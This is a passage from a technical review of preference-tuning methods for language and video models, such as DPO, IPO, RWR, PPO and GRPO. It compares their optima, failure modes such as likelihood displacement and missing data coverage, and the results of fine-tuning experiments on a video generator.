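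Azar and colleagues, who introduced IPO, derived it from an objective that they call Ψ-PO. As *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) presents it, the policy's outputs y compete against outputs y′ from a fixed source μ:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\left(\Psi\left(P(y \text{ preferred to } y')\right)\right) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

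Ψ can be any non-decreasing function that converts a probability of winning into a reward. If Ψ is the log-odds, a 73% chance of winning gives a reward of about 1 and an 88% chance gives about 2. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), this choice gives DPO's optimum if the Bradley-Terry model holds. If Ψ leaves the probability unchanged, the result is IPO, which does not need that assumption. The two methods differ most in practice when one output always wins. Its log-odds reward is infinite, so no KL penalty can balance it, whereas its reward under IPO is at most 1.

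Suppose that people compare all pairs of the three videos equally often and vote as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. The average win rates of U, V and W are 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70, counting a video as winning half the time against itself. With beta at 1, IPO's optimum is 0.43, 0.31 and 0.26, while DPO's is 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. Lowering IPO's beta to 0.2 would make the two agree, but only because the rewards in the example are evenly spaced. If W had a reward of 5, its lead over V would be 4 times V's lead over U in reward but only 2.6 times in win rate, so no single beta for IPO could make the two optima agree.

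In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) generalize the loss instead of the objective. They treat predicting which output wins as a classification problem and apply various classification losses from statistics to the gap in implicit reward. The logistic loss gives DPO, the squared loss gives IPO, and the hinge loss, which is zero once the gap is wide enough, gives SLiC. Losses not previously used for preference tuning, such as AdaBoost's exponential loss, give new methods.

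Their main theorem is that the policy that minimizes the loss is also the optimum of the KL-regularized objective, for a reward function that minimizes the same loss. That reward function depends on f, so the theorem does not prove that all these methods share an optimum. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the logistic loss recovers the true reward up to a constant, while the squared loss recovers the average win rate. A developer who changes only the algorithm's loss and keeps the same preference data is therefore also choosing a different reward. This makes reward and algorithm harder to separate than the claim about their importance assumes.

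Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, describe an even wider range of methods, including PPO and KTO, as special cases of a single pairwise loss, but their theorem covers only DPO, IPO and SLiC. KTO learns from individual outputs labelled good or bad, and they give it a separate loss that contains no pairs. Their classification of methods by preference model, regularization and data is useful for comparison, but it does not show that the methods share an optimum.

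### Each method as a weight on the gradient

A wider formula describes the training updates instead of the loss. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a language model for mathematics, expresses the gradient of each method as an average over its data. Leaving out the division into tokens, the formula is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \text{data}}\left(w(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right)$$

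A positive weight w makes an output more likely, and a negative weight makes it less likely. Methods can differ in the source of the data, the source of the reward, and the algorithm, which turns rewards into weights. SFT gives every output a weight of 1. Rejection sampling gives correct answers a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0. DPO gives the chosen output a positive weight and the rejected output a negative weight of the same size. PPO uses the advantage as the weight, which is an estimate of how much better an output is than expected.

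*DeepSeekMath* also introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples a group of outputs for each prompt and does not use PPO's second network. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, divides the result by the group's standard deviation, and adds a term for the KL penalty. For both PPO and GRPO, the report's derivation assumes only one update after each round of sampling. With more updates, the weights also depend on PPO's clipping, which cancels updates when the policy has moved too far.

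The next table gives the initial weights for U, V and W when each appears once, and the final policy each method would reach with beta at 1. For SFT, rejection sampling and RWR, this is the policy reached when the data comes from the reference model.

| Method | Initial weights (U, V, W) | Optimum (U, V, W) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1, 1, 1 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 |
| Rejection sampling that keeps V and W | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0.60, 0.40 |
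| RWR as derived | 0.36, 0.97, 2.65 | 0.18, 0.29, 0.53 |
| Leave-one-out REINFORCE | −1.5, 0, 1.5 | 0.18, 0.29, 0.53 |
| DPO, many votes per pair | −0.61, 0, 0.61 | 0.18, 0.29, 0.53 |
| DPO, one vote per pair | −1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| IPO, one vote per pair | −1, 0, 1 | 0.38, 0.32, 0.30 |
| GRPO, groups of three | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | 0.25, 0.21, 0.54 |

A method's initial weights are a poor predictor of its optimum. With one vote per pair, DPO and IPO start with identical weights, but DPO ends up producing only W, while IPO produces U most often. Their weights diverge during training because IPO's shrink to zero at a fixed gap and DPO's never quite reach zero. RWR and leave-one-out REINFORCE start with very different weights but reach the same policy.

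*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) derives a weight of r − β log(π_θ/π_ref) for the KL-regularized objective. At the tilted distribution, this weight is 1.03 for all three videos. Probabilities must sum to one, so they cannot all rise together. Equal weights on a policy's own samples therefore cancel on average, and training stops at the tilted distribution.

In *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, Vojnovic and Yun (2025) explain why GRPO ends at a different policy. Ignoring clipping, they look for policies that a further GRPO update would leave unchanged. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which removes their scale, so rewards of 0, 10 and 20 would give the same result as 0, 1 and 2. GRPO's designers meant its penalty to estimate the usual KL divergence, but near such a policy the penalty's gradient matches that of the divergence with the two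 distributions swapped.

For a question with one right and one wrong answer, Vojnovic and Yun solve the equations exactly. Suppose the reference model answers correctly 20% of the time and beta is 1. GRPO raises this to 45% (the square root of 0.2) with groups of two and to 67% with very large groups, whatever the difference in reward between the two answers. The tilted distribution gives 22% if the difference is 0.1, 40% if it is 1, and nearly 100% if it is 10. Correcting the penalty and no longer dividing by the standard deviation together make GRPO's optimum similar to the usual one. The discrepancy matters less when beta is small. At 0.04, the default in a widely used library, GRPO gives the right answer at least 96% of the time, and so does the tilted distribution for a reward difference of 1.

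Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025) split the weight further in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*. They write the update as a product of four parts: a mask that switches off unstable updates, a divisor, the advantage, and the gradient of the output's probability. The divisor, which they call the "reference policy", is the current policy's probability for SFT, the probability under the policy that generated the sample for PPO, and 1 for some offline methods. Despite its name, it is not the frozen starting model. They cover SFT, PPO, GRPO and several variants, but not DPO.

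They also propose a common objective, which is not the one behind RWR and DPO:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left(r(x,y)\right) - \mu\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{\mathrm{demo}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\right)$$

The penalty keeps the policy close to a set of demonstrations, π_demo, and takes its arguments in the reverse order. If the demonstrations follow the reference model's distribution and μ is 1, the optimum for the three videos is 0.21, 0.22 and 0.57, which differs from the tilted distribution. SFT follows only the gradient of the penalty, and REINFORCE without a KL penalty follows only the gradient of the reward. Although two objectives can always be added to form one, a method that optimizes only one of them will not necessarily achieve the other.

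Lv and colleagues point out that the methods still differ, because the choices for the four parts make different trade-offs between bias (systematic error in the gradient) and variance (random error). This motivates their hybrid method, which imitates a demonstration when all eight of the model's attempts at a problem fail and uses RL otherwise. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model for mathematics, the hybrid averaged 52.7% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 44.5% for SFT and 43.1% for GRPO. The gain does not measure the effect of the algorithm alone, because the data also differ. SFT learns from demonstrations, while GRPO learns from the model's own attempts.

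### Reward score matching for images and video

*Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) unifies methods for diffusion models and the closely related flow models through the score, which is the gradient of the log-density of noisy images. The score gives the direction in which a small change makes a noisy image more probable. It is unrelated to the scores a reward model assigns. A diffusion model's noise prediction is equivalent to an estimate of the score, so changing the score changes what the model generates.

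The reward-tilted distribution has a counterpart at each noise level t. It equals the reference model's distribution of noisy images, multiplied by exp(V_t/β) and normalized. The value V_t is, roughly, the reward that a noisy image can be expected to lead to. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and taking the gradient removes the normalizer, which is a constant:

$$\text{target score} = \text{reference score} + \frac{1}{\beta}\,\nabla V_t$$

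At the end of denoising, the value is just the reward. Suppose the image is a single pixel whose brightness x, under the reference model, follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The reference score is then −x. If the reward equals the brightness and beta is 1, the value gradient is 1, so the target score is 1 − x, which is the score of a normal distribution with mean 1.

Lee and colleagues show that many methods, including versions of REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO for images, minimize the squared difference between the model's score and this kind of target. Some add a term that keeps the model close to its previous version. The methods differ mainly in how they estimate the value gradient, also called the guidance, which no one can compute exactly for a real generator.

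Some methods guess the finished image from the noisy one in a single step and differentiate the reward at that guess, which requires a differentiable reward. Their estimates vary little from sample to sample but are badly biased at high noise levels, where the guess is an average of many possible images. PPO and GRPO instead finish the denoising, score the result, and multiply the reward by the random noise added at the current step. If noise in some direction tends to lead to high rewards, the average of these products points in that direction. This works with any reward and is unbiased, but it needs many samples. In a two-dimensional test where Lee and colleagues could calculate the true guidance, the least biased estimator was not always the most accurate for a given amount of computation.

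Methods also vary in how strongly the reward affects each noise level. Successful methods that differentiate the reward put most of their weight on low noise levels, where their bias is small. Improved versions of GRPO put more weight on high noise levels, because their random error is largest at low ones. Lee and colleagues concentrated extra samples on high noise levels, where the content of an image takes shape. Their version reached a score of 0.97 on GenEval, a benchmark that tests whether images contain the objects the prompt describes, five times as fast as an earlier GRPO method. However, they took the earlier method's results from a published graph instead of running it again.

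These methods share the form of a target score, but some of their differences change the target distribution as well as the speed. In some methods, a factor that depends on the noise level multiplies the guidance inside the target. If that factor is 0.5 for the single pixel, the target score becomes 0.5 − x and the average brightness becomes 0.5 instead of 1. This has the same effect as doubling beta at that noise level. A biased estimate of the guidance also moves the target.

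Reward score matching explains little about the methods in Furuta and colleagues' video work because it mostly describes online methods, which generate new images during training. Lee and colleagues state that it does not cover offline preference methods such as Diffusion-DPO. It also narrowly excludes reward-weighted likelihood training, the family that includes RWR, because the gradients are slightly different.

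### What a common formula proves

Nearly every method fits the gradient-weight formula because of the chain rule. If a loss depends on the model only through the log-probabilities of some outputs, its gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of those log-probabilities. A method that trained a generator to produce its worst videos would also fit, with the signs of the weights reversed. The fact that two methods fit the formula is therefore no evidence that they lead to the same policy.

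A proof that methods share an optimum must show that the free parts do not affect it. Subtracting a baseline in REINFORCE does not change the optimum. Neither does changing the distance in reward-aware preference optimization, if the targets are finite and consistent. IPO's fixed gap, GRPO's division by the standard deviation and a noise-dependent factor on the guidance all change it. The effect of the data source depends on the method. RWR's optimum changes with the frequencies of the outputs in the dataset. DPO with many votes per pair would still recover the tilted distribution from a dataset with extra copies of U, as long as the comparisons link all the outputs and the votes follow the Bradley-Terry model.

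Losses with different optima can still perform similarly in practice. Tang and colleagues compared several of their losses, including on a summarization task, and found similar performance once they had tuned beta for each. This result supports the view that the choice among these losses matters little, but it is experimental and does not follow from their theorem.

A common notation still helps in designing experiments, because it shows which comparisons change only one thing. Ordinary and online rejection sampling use the same weights and answer checker, and differ only in whether the samples come from the starting model or the current one. In *DeepSeekMath*, the two performed about equally well early in training, but the online version was clearly better later, so the source of the data made the difference. GRPO outperformed online rejection sampling, which *DeepSeekMath* attributes to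 GRPO's more informative weights. But GRPO also used a reward model in place of the answer checker, so that comparison changed both the reward and the algorithm.

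## Theory: why a shared objective does not make the algorithms interchangeable

RWR as derived, DPO with many votes per pair, and PPO with a KL penalty all have the reward-tilted distribution as their optimum. They are interchangeable only if training reaches that optimum or every method misses it in the same way. Methods that learn from comparisons reach it only if people choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. All the methods also need unlimited data, a dataset that covers every relevant output, a network that can represent the tilted distribution, and training that runs to completion. No real training run meets all these conditions, and failing to meet one affects the methods differently.

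### Preferences that no reward can explain

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of a preference equal the difference between two rewards, so the log-odds around a cycle of any three outputs must add up to zero. The videos U, V and W from the earlier example have rewards 0, 1 and 2, so the log-odds are 1 for V over U, 1 for W over V, and −2 for U over W. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) average the square of this sum over random triples of outputs and prove that the average is zero exactly when some set of rewards reproduces all the preferences.

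Preferences that run in a circle violate the condition, but so do some with a clear ranking. Suppose W beats V, V beats U and W beats U, each 73% of the time. The log-odds then add up to 1 instead of 0. If the dataset compares each pair equally often, DPO's best fit predicts 66% for V over U and for W over V, and 80% for W over U, so all three predictions are wrong. Wills and colleagues show that a larger network can remove error caused by limited capacity, but not this error.

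DPO largely shares this failure with two-stage training, in which developers train a reward model and then optimize the policy against it with a method such as PPO. A reward model also assigns one number to each output, so it makes the same errors. According to *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024), which introduced IPO, the two methods have the same optimum even in some cases where the Bradley-Terry model does not hold. RWR with numerical scores avoids the problem because it uses no comparisons.

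### One label per pair

DPO's target gap is infinite whenever all the recorded votes on a pair agree, even if people in general disagree. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give the example of an output that people prefer 80% of the time. Three voters will all choose it 51% of the time, and if a pair has only one vote, this condition is always met. When the votes all agree, DPO's optimum gives the losing output zero probability, even though one person in five would have preferred it.

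Changing beta does not prevent the extreme solution. The weight of a unanimous pair in DPO's gradient falls from 0.27 at a gap of 1 to 0.007 at a gap of 5, but it never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the gap. With a larger beta, a smaller change in the policy produces the same gap. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that this slows the policy's movement toward the extreme solution but does not change where it ends.

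IPO's target gap of 1/2 in implicit reward keeps the change in the policy finite, so β controls the distance from the reference model again. The implicit reward is β times a log-ratio, so the log-ratios of the two outputs should differ by 1/(2β). With β at 1, training on one pair stops when the odds of the chosen output over the rejected one have grown by a factor of 1.6, and with β at 0.1, the factor is 148.

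In principle, two-stage training has the same problem as DPO, because the reward model's loss is also lowest when rewards are infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that it is safer in practice because developers regularize the reward model, which then underfits. Its rewards stay finite, so the KL penalty can balance them. DPO has no separate reward model and so lacks this protection, although early stopping can partly replace it. Datasets with one vote per pair are common, so DPO, IPO and two-stage training can have three different targets on the same labels.

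The methods can also perform differently when all the rewards are finite but data is scarce. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* analyses two-token outputs whose reward depends on only k of d features. A reward model can exploit this sparsity, but a DPO policy cannot, because choosing the first token well also depends on what the reference model is likely to write next, which mixes the sparse reward with a complicated distribution. With n comparisons, the error in the learned reward is about k·log(d)/n for the reward model and at least about d/n for DPO.

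With 10 relevant features out of 1,000 and a million comparisons, these errors are 0.00007 and 0.001, ignoring constants. However, the smaller figure requires an estimator that limits the number of features directly, which is hard to compute. For a computationally efficient estimator, the paper guarantees only an error of about 0.008, which is worse than DPO's lower bound. The theorem therefore shows that a reward model can use data better than DPO, but not that an ordinary one will. In small experiments in the same paper, using GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons, a separate reward model learned the preferences better than DPO did as the data became scarcer.

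### Outputs missing from the data

Suppose the dataset contains U and V but not W, the best video. RWR imitates only what it has, so its target gives W no probability. DPO's loss contains only the ratio between V and U, which many votes would fix at 1.63. It does not contain the probability of W, so very different policies have exactly the same loss:

| Policy | U | V | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWR's target | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0 |
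| DPO, W rare | 0.376 | 0.614 | 0.01 |
| DPO, the tilted distribution | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DPO, W dominant | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.99 |

A real network is less free than this because it starts from the reference model and treats similar outputs similarly. The final probability of W therefore depends on the starting point, the architecture and the optimizer, not on any reward. The loss would allow the same 99% if W were a video of static noise, so a high probability would be a good result here only because W happens to be good.

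Missing outputs are more dangerous when there is only one label per pair. Fisch and colleagues consider a dataset in which no output appears in more than one pair, and a model that can set each output's probability separately. DPO's loss then reaches its minimum whenever all the rejected outputs have zero probability and all the chosen ones have any probability above zero. A policy can therefore minimize the loss while almost never producing the chosen outputs and putting nearly all its probability on outputs that nobody has judged.

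PPO would generate W itself, since the reference model produces it 20% of the time, so the reward model would score W and the KL penalty would include it. Raheja and Pochhi report a theorem by Song and colleagues that expresses this advantage in terms of coverage. DPO and similar offline methods can reach the optimal policy only if the data cover the outputs of every candidate policy, whereas online RL needs data covering only the optimal policy's outputs. The example fails even this weaker condition, because the optimal policy produces W about half the time and the data don't include it. The reward model would therefore score W without having been trained on it, and the score could be wrong.

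### Forward and reverse KL with two peaks

When a network cannot represent the tilted distribution π*, RWR and PPO converge to different approximations of it. RWR minimizes the forward KL divergence, KL(π* ‖ π_θ), which heavily penalizes assigning low probability to outputs that are common under π*. PPO minimizes the reverse KL divergence, KL(π_θ ‖ π*), which does not directly penalize omitting good outputs.

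For example, suppose the outputs are points on a line in two clusters, centred at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. The reference model produces the left cluster 80% of the time. Outputs on the left have a reward of 0, and those on the right 1. With beta at 1, the tilted distribution has about 60% of its probability on the left and 40% on the right. Suppose also that the policy can only be a single normal distribution.

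*Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) explains that forward KL gives the policy the same mean and variance as the whole target. The mean is about −0.6 and the standard deviation is 3.1. This policy covers both clusters, but 25% of its outputs fall between −1 and 1, compared with only 2% of the target. An image generator with this fault would produce many images that blend two good styles without matching either.

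Reverse KL places the policy on one cluster. For clusters that do not overlap, *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, calculates the reverse KL of a policy that covers just one as minus the logarithm of that cluster's share. This is 0.51 for the left cluster and 0.92 for the right, so the best fit is on the left and drops the cluster with the higher reward. The right cluster is also a local optimum, so a policy that starts near it may stay there.

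The preferred cluster depends on beta. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) derives the beta at which two outputs are equally likely under the tilted distribution. This beta equals the difference in their rewards divided by the difference in their log-probabilities under the reference model. For the two clusters, it is 1/log(4), or 0.72. As beta falls below this value, the best reverse-KL fit jumps from −3 to 3, while the mean of the forward-KL fit moves gradually past 0.

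GX-Chen and colleagues stress that the contrast between the divergences depends on the policy being restricted. In their simulations, a flexible policy matched both peaks whichever divergence it minimized. They attribute much of the loss of variety in RL to the objective itself. If two outputs are equally likely under the reference model and differ in reward by only 0.1, a beta of 0.001 makes the better one about 10⁴³ times as likely. An algorithm that produces only the better output has solved that problem correctly. This supports the view that the objective matters more than the algorithm, at least for networks large enough to represent several peaks.

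### Limited policies and limited reward models

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO picks, from the rewards its network can express, those that best predict the preferences. This does not minimize the divergence between policies in either direction. Pairs that occur more often in the dataset count more. If the network can express the true rewards, these frequencies do not affect the optimum. Otherwise, they can determine whether training helps or harms.

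Their example has three outputs with the same differences in reward as U, V and W. The reference model produces all three equally often. The policy has a single adjustable parameter, so it can make V more likely only by making W less likely, and the reverse. The votes are unlimited and follow the Bradley-Terry model. With beta at 10, the possible results are:

| Training | U (reward 0) | V (reward 1) | W (reward 2) | Expected reward |
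|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between U and V | 33.2% | 36.7% | 30.1% | 0.97 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between V and W | 33.3% | 31.7% | 35.0% | 1.02 |
| Two-stage training with accurate rewards | 33.3% | 31.7% | 35.0% | 1.02 |

When most comparisons are between U and V, DPO raises V's probability to fit those comparisons and lowers W's as a side effect. The policy becomes worse than the reference model, even though the dataset covers every output and training finds the exact minimum of the loss. Two-stage training avoids this because its reward model can learn all three rewards. PPO then finds the best value for the policy's single parameter.

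The advantage reverses when the reward model is the weaker part. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* compares the best policies that DPO and two-stage training can reach with unlimited data:

| Which model is too limited | Result |
|---|---|
| Neither | Tie |
| Only the policy | Two-stage training is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| Only the reward model | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better |
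| Both, and they can express the same rewards | Tie, but online DPO can beat both |
| Both, and one can express more rewards than the other | Either can win |

Drawing fresh pairs during training does not fix DPO when only the policy is too limited. The paper also argues that, when the two models are the same size, the policy is more likely than the reward model to be too limited. A reward model only has to judge a finished response, whereas a policy has to anticipate at every token how the response will turn out. This resembles the generation-verification gap, the idea that checking an answer is easier than producing it.

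The researchers tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large. When they weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, two-stage training beat online DPO. When they instead weakened the reward model by training only its last block and output layer, online DPO did better. Three runs with a small, old model confirm the direction of the effects but not their size in current systems.

### Pushing down rejected outputs

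Developers also stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, so the result depends on how the algorithm changes the model during training as well as on where the optimum lies. Raheja and Pochhi note that DPO's link to the KL penalty holds only at the optimum and does not restrain the policy during training. Furuta and colleagues hold that no offline method is superior in principle, but they acknowledge that DPO lowers the likelihood of undesirable samples while RWR does not. This gives DPO a direct way to unlearn a fault. DPO can also make the chosen output less likely, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

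A preferred output's probability should sometimes fall. In the running example, V beats U but loses to W, and the optimum lowers V's probability from 0.30 to 0.29. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that a small DPO step raises an output's likelihood only when the output wins more often than the current policy predicts. The fall is harmful when the lost probability goes to a worse output.

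Razin and colleagues trace these cases to parameter sharing. If a model could adjust each output separately, raising the chosen output and lowering the rejected one would always make the chosen one more likely. But in a language model, each token has a vector, and a DPO step on one-token answers moves the model's internal state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the two tokens are similar, their vectors mostly cancel, and the remaining direction may point toward a token with the opposite meaning.

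Suppose a model answers "No" 85% of the time, "Never" 5% and "Yes" 10%, and DPO trains it to prefer "No" to "Never". Each token has a logit, a number that the model exponentiates and normalizes to get the token's probability. If a training step lowers the logit of "No" by 2 and that of "Never" by 3 but raises that of "Yes" by 2, the probabilities become 13%, 0.3% and 86%. The loss falls as intended, because "No" goes from 17 to 46 times as likely as "Never", but the model now usually gives the opposite answer, "Yes".

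Razin and colleagues observed this when training each model on a single prompt. With OLMo-1B, a small open language model, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average at its lowest point, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. They found similar effects with IPO, so a finite target gap does not prevent displacement. In a larger experiment, they used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the likelihoods of chosen and rejected responses also fell sharply on test data.

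### How far the data are to blame

Those who think reward and data matter more than the algorithm can reply that better data would close many of these gaps. Several votes per pair would make DPO's target gaps finite wherever the voters disagree, and new samples could supply missing outputs. Razin and colleagues themselves recommend filtering the data. They removed the pairs whose two responses had the most similar internal representations in the model, and this preserved refusals better than adding an SFT term to the loss.

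Balanced data also removes the problem in the example from Gopalan and colleagues. With equally many comparisons of all three pairs, DPO raises W to 34.8%, almost the best possible value. If the other two pairs are compared equally often, DPO lowers W only when U and V are compared more than about 3.6 times as often as either other pair. Even *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* attributes the difference between DPO and two-stage training to the quality of the reward each learns, explicitly or implicitly.

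The reward is partly a product of the algorithm, since DPO and a reward model can learn different rewards from the same comparisons. The same flaw in a dataset also harms some algorithms more than others. When each pair has only one vote, DPO's target for the margin between the two outputs is infinite, while IPO's is finite. RWR gives no support to outputs missing from the dataset, and DPO gives them an almost arbitrary probability. Developers cannot always repair a fixed dataset, and Gopalan and colleagues treat the balance of pairs in the dataset as beyond the learner's control.

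Changing the algorithm can make up for some of these flaws. Fisch and colleagues trained a reward model, then fitted the policy's implicit rewards to that model's scores, still offline. This method performed similarly to DPO on unbiased preference data and significantly better on biased data. Gopalan and colleagues proposed AuxDPO, which adds a trainable number to each output's implicit reward. These numbers account for the part of the reward that the policy cannot express, and a constraint keeps them from changing which policy is best.

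They tested AuxDPO with Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test in many subjects. The model trained either on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, or on pairs made from other questions in the test itself:

| Training data | DPO | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 27.1% | 39.3% |
| Pairs from MMLU-Pro | 46.6% | 52.0% |

Changing the data raised DPO's score by 19.5 points, more than switching to AuxDPO did on either dataset. But training on a test's own questions is an unusually large improvement in data, and AuxDPO beat DPO by 12.2 points on UltraFeedback without any new data. Its advantage shrank to 5.4 points on the better-matched pairs, as one would expect if the algorithm matters most when the data are poor.

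## Experiments on video and image generators

Furuta and colleagues argue that no offline algorithm is superior in principle. To test how much the choice matters in practice, they fine-tuned one video generator ten times, pairing each of two algorithms, RWR and DPO, with each of five rewards. Across all prompts, changing the reward could improve the results more than changing the algorithm, but on prompts outside the training set, the algorithm often made the larger difference.

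### Ten versions of one video generator

Furuta and colleagues pretrained a 3-billion-parameter video generator on Something-Something-V2, a dataset of 160,000 short videos of people handling everyday objects. The generator consists of a base model that produces a low-resolution video and a second model that increases the resolution. They fine-tuned only the base model, which has 1.6 billion parameters.

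They selected 160 prompts from the same dataset, all describing movements that video generators often get wrong. The prompts involve taking an object out of a container, moving several objects at once, folding cloth, pulling something in a given direction or knocking something off a table. They trained on 120 prompts and held out 40. The pretrained model produced 128 videos for each training prompt, 15,360 in total, and every reward scored the same videos. The experiment therefore varies the reward and the algorithm but not the set of outputs.

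Four of the rewards are automatic metrics. CLIP measures how well a frame matches the prompt, HPSv2 and PickScore predict which images people prefer, and optical flow measures motion between frames. The fifth reward is AI feedback from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that can interpret video. Gemini receives the prompt and eight frames, and accepts the video if it shows the task completed without glitches or violations of physics. In a preliminary test, Gemini favoured a real video over a generated one 90.3% of the time.

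Each fine-tuned model then generated 32 videos per prompt, and the reported averages cover the top 8. Furuta and colleagues also reported the best result among the last five saved versions of each model. Both choices raise the scores, so the results describe what a model can do at its best, not its typical output. Human raters accepted or rejected videos under the same instructions as Gemini, with these acceptance rates:

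| Reward | RWR, all prompts | DPO, all prompts | RWR, held-out prompts | DPO, held-out prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 23.5% | 24.5% | 12.5% | 23.4% |
| HPSv2 | 24.9% | 26.0% | 21.6% | 25.0% |
| PickScore | 22.2% | 25.1% | 11.6% | 22.5% |
| Optical flow | 24.1% | 26.2% | 10.0% | 24.1% |
| AI feedback | 31.1% | 34.1% | 23.4% | 28.1% |

The pretrained model scored 19.4% on all prompts and 18.1% on the held-out ones. SFT on the same videos without any reward scored 21.1% and 13.4%.

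### Human ratings over all prompts

Across all prompts, replacing the best metric with AI feedback as the reward adds 6.2 points for RWR and 7.9 for DPO. Replacing RWR with DPO adds between 1.0 and 3.0 points, depending on the reward. On this measure, the reward matters more than the algorithm, as Furuta and colleagues claim.

The size of the reward effect depends on including AI feedback. The best and worst of the four metrics differ by only 2.7 points for RWR and 1.6 for DPO, about as much as the two algorithms differ. A study limited to these metrics would not have shown that the reward matters more than the algorithm.

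The percentages are consistent with eight rated videos per prompt, or 1,280 ratings for each model. If the ratings were independent, the standard error of a difference between two models would be a little under 2 points. The gains from AI feedback are three to four times this standard error. No single difference between RWR and DPO reaches twice the standard error, but DPO is ahead with all five rewards, so its advantage is probably real. The true uncertainty is larger than this estimate, because videos made for the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together.

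RWR with accept-or-reject labels from AI feedback amounts to SFT on only the accepted videos, so comparing it with SFT on all the videos isolates the value of selecting data. Removing the rejected videos raised human acceptance by 10.0 points on both the training and held-out prompts.

### Held-out prompts

Three quarters of the prompts in the overall average are training prompts. On these, RWR and DPO differ by at most 2.4 points, and RWR scores higher when the reward is CLIP or optical flow. On the held-out prompts, DPO scores higher with every reward, by 3.4 to 14.1 points.

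The largest gap between RWR and DPO occurs with optical flow, where raters accepted 10.0% of RWR's videos and 24.1% of DPO's. Across rewards, DPO's acceptance rate varies by only 5.6 points and RWR's by 13.4, so the choice of reward matters much more with RWR. DPO with CLIP, HPSv2 or optical flow matched or beat RWR with AI feedback, the best reward in the study.

With 320 ratings per model, the standard error of a difference between two models is about 3 points. The algorithms differ by far more than that with CLIP, PickScore and optical flow as rewards. Their differences with HPSv2 and AI feedback could be due to chance, as could the difference between DPO's best and worst rewards. The held-out results are therefore strong evidence that RWR can fail on new prompts, but weak evidence about which reward suits DPO.

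With those same three metrics, RWR and SFT both performed worse on new prompts than the pretrained model. Furuta and colleagues suggest that both overfit because, unlike DPO, neither lowers the likelihood of bad videos.

The version of RWR used may also be part of the cause. It weights each video by the reward itself, so it comes close to SFT if the rewards vary little relative to their average, which is about 1.9 for CLIP. The similar held-out scores, 12.5% for RWR with CLIP and 13.4% for SFT, fit this explanation. DPO uses only which of two videos scored higher, so a narrow range of rewards doesn't weaken its training signal in the same way.

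DPO also changed the generator's other abilities less than RWR or SFT did. On about 8,500 further prompts from the same dataset, Furuta and colleagues measured Fréchet video distance, a statistical distance between generated and real videos. The distance was 10.8 for the pretrained model, 12.0 after DPO with AI feedback, 13.6 after RWR with AI feedback and 14.1 after SFT. DPO's loss compares the policy with the reference model throughout training, but the loss in this version of RWR does not.

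When Furuta and colleagues measured each model by the reward it was trained on, DPO improved on the pretrained model in all ten comparisons, five on training prompts and five on held-out ones. By their published figures, it beat RWR in six of the ten. They conclude from these results that subtle algorithmic choices can make a significant difference, which qualifies their statement that attention should go to the reward and the data.

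### Gemini as both labeller and judge

Gemini labelled the training videos and also judged the fine-tuned models. One would expect this to exaggerate the benefit of training on Gemini's labels, but its scores show a smaller benefit than the human ratings do:

| Judge | Pretrained model | Gain from AI feedback over the best metric, RWR | The same gain, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 19.4% | 6.2 points | 7.9 points |
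| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 52.7% | 0.5 points | 1.5 points |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 1.1 points | 0.3 points |

Ratings from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which supplied no training labels, also showed little difference. Both models rated far more videos as acceptable than people did. The main evidence for AI feedback as the best reward is therefore the human ratings, which avoid the circularity but come from a single experiment.

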